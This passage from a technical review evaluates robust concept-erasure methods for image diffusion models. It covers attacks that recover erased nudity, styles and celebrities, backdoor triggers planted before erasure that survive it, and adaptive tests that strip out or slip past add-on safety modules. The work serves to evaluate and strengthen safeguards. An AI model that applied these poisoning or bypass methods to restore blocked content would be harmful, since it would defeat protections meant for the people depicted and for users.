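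The vulnerability also affects Stable Diffusion v2.1 and FLUX. On version 2.1, the whole-denoiser trigger brought back, in 91.20% of pictures, celebrities that RECE had erased. The team could not get Receler or AdvUnlearn to work on that version. On FLUX, the same kind of trigger nearly tripled the number of exposed body parts in pictures generated after erasure with either ESD or UCE.

A random string contains no information about what a bird or a celebrity looks like, and the attacker doesn't train the model after the erasure, so if the trigger works, the erased weights must still be able to draw the concept. This is stronger evidence of retention than relearning. But the attacker linked the trigger to the concept before the erasure, so the result doesn't show that an unpoisoned model contains a similar link.

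### Why the inner attack can miss a trigger

The whole-denoiser attack minimises almost the same loss as the inner attacks of AdvUnlearn and Receler, but it changes the weights for a fixed input, while the inner attacks vary the input with the weights fixed. The planted trigger is therefore very close to the kind of input the inner attacks are designed to find, and it would count as a success if the search ever reached it.

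The search used in adversarial training is unlikely to try a planted trigger because it starts beside the concept's name. AdvUnlearn and Receler both keep the name in the prompt while they search, whereas the attacker can use the trigger alone. Gradient descent moves from its starting point in directions that reduce the loss, and those steps may never lead to the trigger. A random string can have vectors far from anything near the name, and the poisoner's extra loss terms keep the model's behaviour on other prompts normal. The search finds a more ordinary weakness, the outer training step suppresses it, and the next round starts beside the name again. RACE, which Braun and colleagues did not test, limits its search to a small box around the name, which would exclude most triggers.

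RECE's results show that distance from the name is not the only factor. The cross-attention trigger still worked in 92.0% of pictures after UCE, but in only 6.3% after RECE. RECE's formula solves for vectors that make the edited key and value matrices give the concept's old output, which is also what the cross-attention trigger makes them do. The formula can find these vectors however far they lie from the name. A trigger spread through the whole denoiser need not reproduce the old output at those matrices, and RECE did no better than UCE against it.

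The text-encoder trigger shows the reverse pattern. The encoder maps the trigger to the concept's own vectors, so erasers that edit the denoiser block it just as they block the concept's name. AdvUnlearn retrains the encoder to handle the name differently, but may leave the trigger mapped to the original vectors. If so, the encoder still passes those vectors to an unchanged denoiser, which draws the object.

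Inner attacks can sometimes weaken a trigger they were not designed for. Against Receler, the whole-denoiser trigger worked best after about 1,000 steps of planting, and more planting made it less effective. Braun and colleagues suspect that a stronger link is easier for Receler's search to detect. Longer erasure also weakened the trigger, but it still worked about half the time after 30 iterations, when Receler had completely suppressed a celebrity's name. Further suppressing the trigger reduced recognition of other celebrities to below 80%. A developer who stops erasing when the name no longer produces the celebrity would therefore leave much of the backdoor in place.

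Other checks might reveal the trigger. An existing detector that monitors the model's internal activations separated triggered prompts from clean ones fairly well, scoring about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing the model's weights with those of a clean copy exposed the cross-attention edits but was less effective for the other weight-based triggers. Braun and colleagues also suggest that developers plant triggers themselves to test an eraser. The tester would then know at least one input that can restore the concept and could check directly whether it still works after erasure.

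## Is the apparent robustness gradient masking, narrow coverage or real removal?

Narrow coverage fits the published results best. Robust erasers usually resist attacks similar to those used in their training, but usually fail against attacks that reach the denoiser by another route. AdvUnlearn and Receler cannot have removed a concept from the base denoiser, because they leave its weights unchanged, and no test has shown removal for RACE, RECE or STEREO. Gradient masking is harder to judge because the published results lack the experiment that would best detect it.

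### What each explanation predicts

When an attack fails, the attacker learns only that this particular search found no restoring input. Let $S$ again be the set of inputs that the inner attack may use, and let

$$m(S)=\min_{c'\in S}\ \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,c')$$

be the attack loss at the best restoring input in that set. Nobody can compute $m(S)$ exactly for a real generator. A search returns some loss at or above it, and a poor search may return one far above it.

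Gradient masking means that $m(S)$ is low but gradient searches do not get near it, because the gradients are close to zero, erratic or misleading. Some input in $S$ still makes the model draw the concept. Narrow coverage means that $m(S)$ is high but $m(S')$ is low for some $S'$ that covers a wider range or a different kind of input. Removal means that no input brings the concept back unless it supplies the concept itself, as a picture of it can.

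| Explanation | New search over the trained inputs | Wider range or different input | Relearning the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | Succeeds if it searches better or avoids gradients | Often succeeds | Faster than learning a new concept |
| Narrow coverage | Fails | Succeeds | Faster than learning a new concept |
| Removal | Fails | Fails | No faster than learning a new concept |

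The same eraser can have both gradient masking and narrow coverage. An attack can also have a high success rate simply because training found the right inputs but failed to suppress the concept on them. When Zhang and colleagues applied AdvUnlearn to the denoiser instead of the text encoder, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 64.79% of nudity prompts, compared with 21.13% for the encoder version. The attack used in training searched the same kind of input both times, so its coverage does not explain the difference.

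### Warning signs from image classifiers

Gradient masking also occurred in earlier defences for image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Multi-step adversarial training was one of the two exceptions, which gives some reason to expect less masking in robust erasers, but not a strong one, because an eraser's gradients pass through a text encoder and a denoiser that a classifier does not have.

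Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones;
- attacks with no limit on the size of the change fall short of 100%;
- random sampling finds successful inputs that gradient searches miss;
- a larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

Black-box attacks have beaten a white-box attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, on two robust erasers. ReLAPSe, which uses no gradients, beat it by more than 80 percentage points on AdvUnlearn's church model, and BEAP, which has access only to the finished images, beat it by 29 points on Receler's nudity model. But the black-box attacks could rewrite the whole prompt, while UnlearnDiffAtk could only add a few tokens, so these gaps are weaker evidence of gradient masking than they would be for a classifier.

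Two other results count against gradient masking in AdvUnlearn. Concept inversion follows gradients through the same retrained encoder and succeeds more often than the prompt attack, so the gradients are still useful to an attacker. Ready-made prompts succeeded on only about 1% of attempts, far less often than gradient attacks run on AdvUnlearn itself. If the gradients were misleading, prompts found on other models would probably have done comparatively well.

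To distinguish gradient masking from narrow coverage, someone would have to let attackers with and without gradients make the same changes to a prompt. A language model could search, without gradients, for the same three or five added tokens that UnlearnDiffAtk may choose. Success would suggest masking, while failure would suggest narrow coverage. One could also loosen the limits on the gradient attack, for example by letting it choose more tokens. *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) varies this number, running an attack called RECORD with 16 and 32 tokens.

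The failure of an unlimited attack is weaker evidence of gradient masking in concept erasure than in classification. An attacker with no limit can always fool a classifier by replacing the picture with one of another class, so a success rate below 100% means that the search failed. With erasure, the attack could also fail because the model has truly lost the concept. A failed attack therefore needs to be run on the unerased model as a control, since the concept is certainly present there.

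In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran concept inversion for nudity on several erased models and, as a control, on the unerased Stable Diffusion v1.4. The attack succeeded in 49.3% of tests against AdvUnlearn and 0.7% against STEREO, but in only 3.5% against the unerased model. STEREO's low score is therefore weak evidence of protection, because the attack nearly failed even where nothing had been erased. Srivatsan and colleagues had reached 94.73% on the unerased model with the same type of attack, so the problem lies in how the attack was run or scored, not in concept inversion itself.

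*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reports another odd result from testing its own eraser for nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 83% of prompts and concept inversion on only 20%, even though concept inversion has a larger search space. This is weak evidence of masking in the embedding space, because UnlearnDiffAtk also succeeded more often than concept inversion against ESD (92% and 69%), UCE (92% and 79%) and DUO (47% and 1%), none of which uses adversarial training. The attacks' set-up is a more likely cause than anything the erasers have in common, since UnlearnDiffAtk fits several tokens to each prompt.

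For the remaining signs there is little to go on:

- **Random sampling.** Extra noise during sampling recovered RECE's erased objects more often than UnlearnDiffAtk did, but it acted on a different input and kept the best of 24 pictures. None of the tests described so far tried random text, which worked well against plain ESD, on a robust eraser.
- **A larger permitted change.** RACE would be the natural subject because its search has a numerical limit, but Kim and colleagues varied that limit only when they attacked ESD, before training RACE. An attack on the finished model at 0.1 and then at 0.2 would show whether the box holds and what happens just outside it.
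- **One-step against iterative attacks.** None of the comparisons covers this for a robust eraser.

### Training with a one-step search

Classifier research gives a specific reason to worry about fast adversarial training. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that classifiers trained on one-step attacks can learn to make those attacks weak instead of resisting strong ones. Attacks transferred from other models still fooled them. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better Than Free*, showed that starting each attack from a random point largely fixes one-step training, but the training can still fail suddenly, leaving a classifier that resists the one-step attack but almost no multi-step attacks.

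AdvUnlearn has a fast variant of this kind. It starts from a random vector $\delta_0$, placed before the concept's name $c$, and takes a single step:

$$\delta=\delta_0-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\,c+\delta_0)\big).$$

The plus sign here means "placed before", and $\alpha$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry's gradient, so every entry moves by exactly $\alpha$. Zhang and colleagues measured 12.13 seconds per iteration, which cuts a run of 1,000 iterations from about 22 hours to 3.4.

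UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 28.87% of nudity prompts against the fast variant, only 11 of 142 prompts more than against the standard version. UnlearnDiffAtk takes 40 iterations, so if the fast variant had learned to resist only single-step attacks, the success rate should have been much closer to the 73.24% for ESD. Still, UnlearnDiffAtk is a gradient attack and might not reveal a broader kind of masking. Zhang and colleagues did not test the fast variant with concept inversion or a gradient-free search.

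Because the gap is small, it is unclear how much the inner search contributes. Its contribution depends partly on how far the search can move.

### How far the inner attack can travel

AdvUnlearn's standard search takes 30 steps of size 0.001. If each step uses the sign rule, no entry of the added vector can end up more than

$$30\times 0.001=0.03$$

from where it started. A token embedding in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 entries, so the whole vector can move by at most $0.03\sqrt{768}\approx 0.83$. It gets that far only if every entry keeps moving in the same direction for all 30 steps. If the directions flipped at random, the typical distance would be about 0.15.

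For comparison, OpenAI's public code for CLIP initialises the entries of token embeddings at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives vectors about 0.55 long and puts two independent ones about 0.78 apart. Training changes these values, so they give only a rough scale. On that scale, the search moves somewhere between 0.25 and 1.5 times the length of a typical embedding. Its range is limited, but larger than the step size of 0.001 might suggest.

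One of the calculation's two assumptions is that the 30-step search uses signed gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues give the sign rule only for the fast variant and describe the 30-step search as gradient descent. With ordinary gradient steps, the distance would depend on the size of the gradients, so 0.03 would not be a limit. A third-party implementation, Eval-Learn's *AdvUnlearn*, labels the search projected gradient descent, which in classifier research usually means signed steps.

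The starting point of each search matters even more. According to the paper, each search starts from a fresh random vector. Eval-Learn sets the start to "latest" by default, as does RamailoTech's *UnlearnDiffAttack*, another third-party package, though it also offers a random start. If "latest" means that each search continues from the previous result, movement could accumulate over 1,000 rounds to as much as 30 per entry, and the limit would no longer restrict the search in practice. The two packages' settings are so similar that they may come from the original code. Anyone attributing AdvUnlearn's weakness to short searches should first check which start produced the published model. Eval-Learn also defaults to five training rounds, which its documentation describes as a demonstration setting and which is far too few to test the published method.

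Concept inversion has no comparable limit and usually runs much longer. When Xiang and colleagues timed STEREO, each of its two rounds included 3,000 updates of the learned embedding, for a total of 6,000. AdvUnlearn takes 30,000 search steps over a full run but splits them into a thousand short searches. STEREO still resists learned embeddings far better. The length of each search may therefore matter more than the number of searches, although the two methods also differ in their losses and in the weights they train.

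By the same arithmetic, if the fast variant kept the step size of 0.001, its single step moved the vector by less than 0.03 in total, about a twentieth of a typical embedding's length. In that case, training used little more than random prefixes, and the full search improved on them by only 11 prompts. Changing the weight of the penalty on drift for harmless prompts had a larger effect, of up to 23 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues do not report the most useful control, a text encoder trained with the same penalty but no attack. Without it, we cannot tell how much of AdvUnlearn's resistance comes from adversarial training.

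### What classifiers showed about unforeseen attacks

Narrow coverage was a known problem with adversarial training before anyone applied it to erasure. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that alter a picture with simulated fog, snow or compression artefacts. They found that training a classifier against one type of distortion, or even several, did not make it robust to types left out of its training.

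The classifier results may be too pessimistic a guide to concept erasure. A classifier must still recognise cats while it resists attacks, whereas an image generator could lose the erased concept entirely and would then resist every attack. But robust erasure training doesn't require the concept to be removed. Its loss depends only on the outputs for inputs that the adversarial search has found, so the generator can satisfy it by redirecting those inputs while keeping the concept.

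### How the explanations fit each eraser

Braun and colleagues' tests with planted triggers give unusually clear evidence that RECE's coverage is narrow. RECE blocked the trigger planted in the cross-attention layers but not the one spread through the whole denoiser. Gradient masking cannot explain that difference, because the testers knew both triggers and did not have to search for them.

RACE is less robust. Concept inversion, a gradient attack that can make larger perturbations than those RACE was trained against, brought back nudity almost as often as it did in plain ESD. This result is consistent with narrow coverage.

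AdvUnlearn's record also looks like narrow coverage, with the reservation about whole-prompt attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that retraining only the first layer of the text encoder was enough for styles and objects, while nudity required more layers. Such a limited change near the input looks more like rerouting certain prompts than removing the concept. Receler is the least certain case, because BEAP's success fits masking and narrow coverage equally well, and the tests include no gradient attack that can rewrite the prompt as freely.

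STEREO, Srivatsan and colleagues' erasure method, shows the sharpest contrast between attacks that use text and attacks that don't. Xiang and colleagues tested an image generator from which STEREO had erased the singer Taylor Swift. Six attacks using prompts or learned embeddings never brought her back, but TINA+, a refined version of the text-free inversion attack TINA, did so in 94% of tests. Gradient masking seems unlikely to explain the six failures, because some of those attacks do not use the erased model's gradients. Extra sampling noise, which needs no gradients either, recovered almost none of the objects STEREO had erased.

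STEREO may remove concepts in a limited sense. The attacks that most clearly beat it supply all or part of a picture of the concept, and neither the relearning studies nor the trigger study tested STEREO. More broadly, *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) cites recent analyses as showing that erased concepts are often suppressed, not removed. Suppression fairly describes RECE, in which planted triggers still worked, and any method that leaves the denoiser unchanged.

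### Three defences that do not train on adversarial prompts

If narrow coverage is the main problem, an eraser that changes how the denoiser handles the concept should resist more kinds of attack, even if it never searches for adversarial prompts. Three defences from 2026 partly test this, though the evidence for each comes from the team that built it.

Push–Pull Anchoring retrains the key and value matrices in cross-attention. Let $p_{\text{e}}$ be the vector for the erased concept, $p_{\text{g}}$ the vector for a generic replacement such as "person", and $W_0$ and $W$ a matrix before and after training. The "push" loss penalises the model while the new output for the concept is still too similar to the old one:

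$$\max\big(\cos(Wp_{\text{e}},W_0p_{\text{e}})-m_{\text{push}},\,0\big).$$

The "pull" loss keeps the new output from straying too far from the generic concept. It compares their similarity with what it was before erasure:

$$\max\left(m_{\text{pull}}-\frac{\cos(Wp_{\text{e}},W_0p_{\text{g}})}{\cos(W_0p_{\text{e}},W_0p_{\text{g}})},\,0\right).$$

Chatthee and colleagues set $m_{\text{pull}}$ to 0.40, so the concept must keep at least 40% of its original similarity to the replacement. Their method changes unrelated pictures much less than STEREO does, scoring 1.43 against STEREO's 139.47 on a measure of how far those pictures drift from the original model's. But it resists attacks less well. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 83% of prompts against it and 8% against STEREO, and concept inversion succeeded on 20% and 4%. Giving up STEREO's search for adversarial embeddings is therefore not enough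 to solve the coverage problem. Chatthee and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remain vulnerable and suggest combining it with that search.

CeFlune, the eraser that Li and colleagues introduced with the IVO attack, first identifies the parts of the model that respond to the concept. The method borrows from brain imaging, which compares brain activity during a task with activity at rest. CeFlune runs the generator with a prompt for the concept and again with an empty prompt, recording how strongly each linear module responds at every denoising step. It selects the modules whose responses to the two prompts are not significantly correlated. It then trains only those modules, steering the model's predictions away from the concept and aligning the modules' responses with those recorded for the empty prompt.

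Li and colleagues report that five attacks, including IVO, had a lower average success rate against CeFlune than against the other erasers compared. IVO attacks through the starting noise, which no robust eraser trains on, so this is relevant evidence for a broader defence. But they also designed IVO, and a low average can hide one attack that works. Their own formal definition of attack resistance uses the worst result over all attacks, which is a better measure because an attacker needs only one attack to succeed.

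VisualErase makes the strongest case. Xiang and colleagues begin with pairs of pictures: one shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it. A Van Gogh painting becomes a realistic scene, a celebrity's face becomes an invented one, and a naked person gets clothes. The numbers are modest, with 1,000 pairs for the style, 50 for the celebrity and 109 for nudity. Training adds noise to the original picture's latent $z^{\text{src}}$ and asks the denoiser for a prediction that leads to the edited picture's latent $z^{\text{ref}}$:

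$$\epsilon^{\text{redir}}_t=\frac{z^{\text{src}}_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z^{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}
=\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\big(z^{\text{src}}-z^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Substituting the definition of the noisy latent gives the second form, in which the target is the real noise plus the difference between the two pictures. The denoiser therefore learns to remove the concept as if it were noise. VisualErase trains it to do this whether the prompt is the picture's own or empty. Another loss keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures close to the base model's.

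The results for Van Gogh's style cover both the text routes and inversion:

| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96% | 60% | 76% | 14.0 |
| RECE | 64% | 40% | 72% | 13.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2% | 44% | 68% | 14.1 |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% | 15.8 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14.7 |

Four other prompt attacks also had a 0% success rate against VisualErase. For Taylor Swift, none of the seven attacks succeeded against it more than 8% of the time. TINA+ succeeded 6% of the time against VisualErase and 94% against STEREO. VisualErase therefore resisted more of the tested attacks than any adversarially trained eraser in the comparison, even though it doesn't search for attacks.

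VisualErase trains the denoiser without text on latents that contain the concept, and TINA+ attacks by running the denoiser in the same way. TINA+ succeeded in 66% of tests when Xiang and colleagues trained only with the prompt, but in 2% when they trained only with the empty prompt. VisualErase's training therefore covers TINA+ in much the way that STEREO's covers concept inversion. Xiang also led the work on TINA and TINA+.

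The choice of weights also mattered. When training used the full loss but changed only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, the ones RECE edits, TINA+ still succeeded in 46% of tests. Changing all the attention layers reduced the rate to zero. Whatever they train against, some erasers may be unable to block this route because they edit too small a part of the denoiser.

For nudity, the result depends on who or what classifies the images. Xiang and colleagues considered the usual detector, NudeNet, too quick to report nudity, so they built a stricter test using a model that interprets images. The test counts only recognisable explicit anatomy as nudity, which excludes, for example, a bare male chest.

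| Nudity-erased model and attack | NudeNet | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | 23.2% | 0.7% |
| STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk | 25.4% | 0% |
| VisualErase, UnlearnDiffAtk | 30.5% | 0% |
| AdvUnlearn, TINA+ | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| STEREO, TINA+ | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase, TINA+ | 19.5% | 0% |

When scored with NudeNet, VisualErase did slightly worse than the two robust erasers against the prompt attack. The team examined the 36 of VisualErase's 118 pictures that NudeNet flagged and found covered people, male torsos, armour and blurred shapes, but no recognisable explicit anatomy. On the 83 labelled pictures used to set its thresholds, the stricter judge had no false positives but missed four of 19 real cases, so it may have missed some nudity where it reported none. VisualErase's advantage under TINA+ is large with either judge. NudeNet's errors also cast doubt on the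 exact nudity rates in other studies that rely on it.

Even a rate of 0% under TINA+ does not establish removal. With very many small steps, the deterministic sampler follows a differential equation. If the denoiser's predictions change smoothly with the latent, each finished latent traces back to exactly one starting noise in any model, erased or not. Some starting noise must therefore make VisualErase generate a picture of Taylor Swift, at least when the sampler takes enough steps. TINA+ may have failed because its gradient search did not find that noise, which would be a form of masking, or because the sampler took too few steps to follow the path from that noise to the picture.

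Noise that makes the model generate the erased concept always exists in principle, so its existence can't show whether the concept was removed. Evidence for removal would be that this noise has become so unusual that random sampling would practically never produce it, and that the model relearns the concept slowly. Xiang and colleagues report neither measurement for VisualErase.

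## What would a convincing test of a robust eraser involve?

A convincing test would include attacks designed for the particular eraser, give them a large search budget, and report the number of test prompts on which at least one attack succeeded. Most of the evaluations described so far instead run a few existing attacks at their usual settings and report a separate success rate for each.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates robustness

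An adaptive attack is designed for the defence under test, with knowledge of how it works. Among researchers defending image classifiers, almost none tested new defences this way in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Even so, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all 13 defences it examined, each from a leading conference. The original teams had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The problem has since recurred with generative models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models, most with success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

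Tramèr and colleagues give an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust. They therefore treat reused attacks as a sanity check, which can expose a weak defence but can't show that a defence is robust. Automated collections of attacks have the same limitation. AutoAttack, one such collection, was tested on four of the thirteen defences and only partly broke two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

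ME-Net deletes random pixels from a picture and reconstructs them before classifying it. Its developers also trained it adversarially, but with an attack that did not average over the randomness. The trained model was 50% accurate against that attack. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random draws at each step, accuracy fell to 32%. The same type of network with ordinary adversarial training keeps more than 40%. They suspect the training attack was too weak to find the worst inputs. A robust eraser trained with an attack that uses little compute runs the same risk, and testing it with a similarly weak attack would hide the problem.

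AdvUnlearn's main test was not adaptive in this sense. Zhang and colleagues ran UnlearnDiffAtk with the settings they had used against ESD a year earlier, without changing the attack to account for the retrained text encoder.

### Designing an attack for each eraser

Tramèr and colleagues recommend finding the component a defence depends on and attacking it with the simplest loss that works. The loss must also measure what the attacker wants. For one classifier defence, the original test used a loss that could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. A corrected loss reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

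The same approach suggests an adaptive test for each of the five robust erasers:

| Eraser | What an attacker could exploit | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | The denoiser is unchanged | Bypass the retrained encoder, or rewrite the whole prompt if the encoder is out of reach |
| Receler | Added modules do all the erasing | Remove the modules, or search for inputs to which they barely respond |
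| RACE | Training covers a small box around the concept's name | Search the prompt vectors with a gradually increasing limit |
| RECE | Each round erases one vector | Search for vectors with little in common with the erased ones |
| STEREO | Training finds one new token embedding at a time | Learn several embeddings together, with repeated restarts |

An added module needs two tests, one for whether an attacker can remove it and one for whether an attacker can work around it. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Acupuncturist* that someone with a local copy can easily bypass external controls by removing the module or running the base model without it. Where this is possible, a prompt attack on the complete system tests only the harder way to bypass the module.

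If an attacker can't remove the modules, for example because a company runs the model on its own servers, the test should check whether the modules respond to the concept in every form. Receler trains its modules to act only where the concept appears in the picture. An attacker with access to gradients could therefore search for a prompt that produces the concept while the modules stay nearly inactive. This would test Receler's mechanism more directly than a standard attack would.

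An adaptive attack can be badly designed. Tramèr and colleagues consider it a warning sign when such an attack does little better than one that ignores the defence. They found this in one of the thirteen evaluations, where a better-designed attack removed nearly all of the defence's apparent benefit.

### Replayed prompts are a weak test

Reusing adversarial prompts found on another model takes little compute, but the prompts may not work well on the new model even before erasure. Xiahou and colleagues reused UnlearnDiffAtk prompts made for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on SDXL-Turbo, a newer generator that needs only one to four denoising steps. Their eraser, ConceptACP, retrains a single cross-attention block without adversarial training.

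| Concept | Unerased SDXL-Turbo | ESD | ConceptACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 36.61% | 30.83% | 5.97% |
| Van Gogh's style | 14.14% | 26.34% | 7.98% |
| Church | 44.32% | 45.45% | 15.91% |
| Parachute | 29.17% | 22.50% | 21.67% |

On a model with nothing erased, the prompts produced Van Gogh's style only 14.14% of the time, so ConceptACP's 7.98% is a modest reduction from a very low starting point. Xiahou and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts transfer poorly between generators but still interpret the results as evidence of strong robustness. The results do show that ConceptACP blocks many of the prompts that do transfer, especially for nudity, but they don't show what would happen if someone searched for prompts against ConceptACP itself. P4D's success rate against AdvUnlearn was far lower with ready-made prompts than in a direct attack, which suggests that the two kinds of test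 can give very different results.

### How many prompts does at least one attack break?

An attacker who has several methods needs only one to work. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each test case before averaging. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if attack $i$ succeeds on prompt $j$ and 0 otherwise. With $n$ prompts, the combined success rate is

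$$C=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i s_{ij}.$$

It is at least as high as the best single attack's rate and at most the sum of all the rates:

$$\max_i r_i\ \le\ C\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\sum_i r_i\Big),\qquad r_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}s_{ij}.$$

AdvUnlearn's nudity results show how wide this range can be. Zhang and colleagues had used 142 nudity prompts in the original UnlearnDiffAtk study, and they followed the same set-up for AdvUnlearn. They do not restate the number of prompts, but all five published rates match whole numbers out of 142:

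| Attack on AdvUnlearn | Success rate | Prompts broken |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 21.13% | 30 |
| Concept inversion | 39.44% | 56 |
| PEZ | 3.52% | 5 |
| PH2P | 5.63% | 8 |
| P4D | 19.72% | 28 |

The first four attacks come from the main comparison. If concept inversion broke every prompt that the other three broke, the four attacks' combined rate is 56 of 142 prompts, or 39.4%. If no two attacks broke the same prompt, it is 99 of 142, or 69.7%. Including P4D, which Zhang and colleagues report separately, raises the upper limit to 89.4%. The published rates alone aren't enough to narrow the range.

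If the four attacks succeeded independently, together they would break about 57% of the prompts. The real figure is probably lower, because an explicit prompt is likely to be easy for every attack. A table with one row per prompt and one column per attack would give the exact figure.

Later attacks have raised the lower limit on the combined success rate considerably. ReLAPSe alone succeeded on 93.66% of nudity prompts against AdvUnlearn, so the combined rate is at least that high if Kolton and colleagues attacked an equivalent model and scored it the same way. Nobody could have predicted this from the 2024 figures alone.

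### How much could the rates vary by chance?

Small test sets add uncertainty. A 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying success rate when an attack has broken a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For 30 successes on 142 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the attack's success rate is about 15% to 29%. The style and object tests used only 50 prompts each. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on one of 50 prompts against AdvUnlearn's erasure of Van Gogh's style, which is consistent with a rate from about 0.4% to 10.5%. Even no successes in 50 is consistent with a rate of up to 7%.

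Comparisons between methods are uncertain too. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 7.7 points higher against AdvUnlearn's one-step variant than against the standard version. If the two runs were independent samples, the interval for that difference would be about −2 to 18 points, so chance alone could explain it. The runs presumably used the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would be more precise, but that requires the result for each prompt.

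A tester would need about 700 prompts to measure an attack success rate near 21% to within three percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 prompts with no successes. These calculations treat the prompts as a random sample of what attackers might try. Near-identical prompts provide less information than their number suggests, and confidence intervals don't account for attacks that nobody ran.

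### Detectors and repeated attempts

A success rate also depends on the detector. Suppose that the concept really appears in a share $t$ of the pictures, and that the detector misses a share $m$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The reported rate is then

$$r=t(1-m)+(1-t)f.$$

If a detector misses 10% of pictures that show the erased concept and wrongly flags 15% of those that don't, a reported rate of 21% corresponds to a true rate of only 8%. Testers can estimate both error rates by having people label a random sample of the erased model's pictures without knowing which model or attack produced them. Labels for ordinary photographs are less useful, because damaged models produce strange pictures that may confuse a detector in ways that photographs don't.

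The unerased model's pictures should go through the same detector, as results from Xiahou and colleagues show. They prompted SDXL-Turbo for Van Gogh's style and generated each picture in one step. Their detector did not detect the style in 57.68% of the unerased model's pictures, although a separate CLIP test recognised it in 89.28%. After ESD, the first detector reported successful erasure in 58.96% of pictures. Without the unerased model's figure, a reader could easily mistake this for substantial erasure.

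A strict threshold can also miss partial recovery, as shown by the gap between ESD's top-one and top-three results for Van Gogh's style. Testers should choose the threshold before running the attacks and also report results for at least one stricter and one looser threshold.

The random starting noise matters too. In the UnlearnDiffAtk tests, Zhang and colleagues kept the random seed and guidance strength that came with each prompt. This makes it easier to attribute a change to the added tokens, but it doesn't show how often the same prompt would work with other seeds. A user can simply press the button again. If a prompt produces the concept with probability $q$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

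$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

At $q=3\%$, a hundred attempts succeed 95% of the time. An attack that tries a hundred pictures therefore needs controls with as many attempts.

Repeated attempts magnify detector errors. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pictures, an attack that stops at the first flagged picture will appear to succeed 87% of the time within a hundred attempts, even if every picture is harmless. A second detector that is not used in the search, as in the BEAP tests, helps catch these errors.

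### How long should the search run?

A tester can check whether more effort still improves an attack, even though they can't prove that the search has run long enough. After finding a better attack on one classifier defence, Tramèr and colleagues doubled its steps from 100 to 200 and added ten random restarts. The classifier's accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which made them more confident in the result. For an eraser, a tester could report the attack's success rate after 40, 80 and 160 iterations, and with more tokens or restarts.

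Such curves are rare partly because the attacks take so long to run. UnlearnDiffAtk took an average of 26.29 minutes per nudity prompt on a professional graphics card, and P4D took 34.70 minutes. At UnlearnDiffAtk's rate, testing a single eraser, concept and seed on one card takes about 62 hours for 142 prompts and would take about five and a half days for 300. That is a lot of computing for a small laboratory, but a developer about to release a model could easily do it.

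Testers could save time by running a fast attack on every prompt and the longer searches only on the prompts it fails to break. The combined success rate is still valid, since a prompt counts as broken once any attack succeeds. But this doesn't give a fair success rate for each attack, because the later ones are tried only on the harder prompts.

### Image quality and the choice of generator

A convincing test needs more than one measure of image quality. AdvUnlearn's nudity model had a far better FID than SalUn's, meaning its pictures looked more like real photographs. But Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP scores to measure how well pictures matched their prompts, using 10,000 ordinary captions. AdvUnlearn scored 0.290, barely above SalUn's 0.287 and below both ESD's 0.302 and the unerased model's 0.311.

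The balance between quality and robustness also depends on settings such as the weight of AdvUnlearn's penalty on drift. Comparing two erasers at one setting each may therefore reflect their developers' priorities more than the methods themselves. A fairer comparison would vary the strength of both erasers and compare attack success rates at equal quality, including accuracy on concepts closely related to the erased one.

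FID figures from different studies are often not comparable. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from real pictures, while Xiahou and colleagues measured it from the unerased model's pictures. By the second method, ESD's nudity model had an excellent FID of 0.69 on SDXL-Turbo with one-step generation, but it had erased nothing. The detector found no nudity in 7.44% of its pictures, the same share as before ESD.

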